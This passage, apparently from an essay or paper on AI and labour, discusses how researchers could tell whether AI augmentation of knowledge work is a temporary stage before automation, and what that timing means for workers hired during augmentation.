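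Usage records can't show whether augmentation is a stage on the way to automation, because the products and the classification of conversations keep changing. Researchers could learn more by following the same task at the same firms through several generations of models, recording error rates, checking time and how often people step in. If firms keep people doing the work after the AI has become reliable enough to do it alone at lower cost, augmentation has lasted for some other reason, such as customers' preferences or legal responsibility. If firms switch to automation soon after, augmentation was a stage. Researchers would also need to record what the workers do next, since people who move on to new tasks have not lost access to knowledge work.

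The timing matters most to people hired because of augmentation. If a firm in Xu and colleagues' model augmented its juniors and later automated their work, the entry requirement would first fall and then rise above its pre-AI level. People hired in between would no longer qualify unless they had learned a good deal since.
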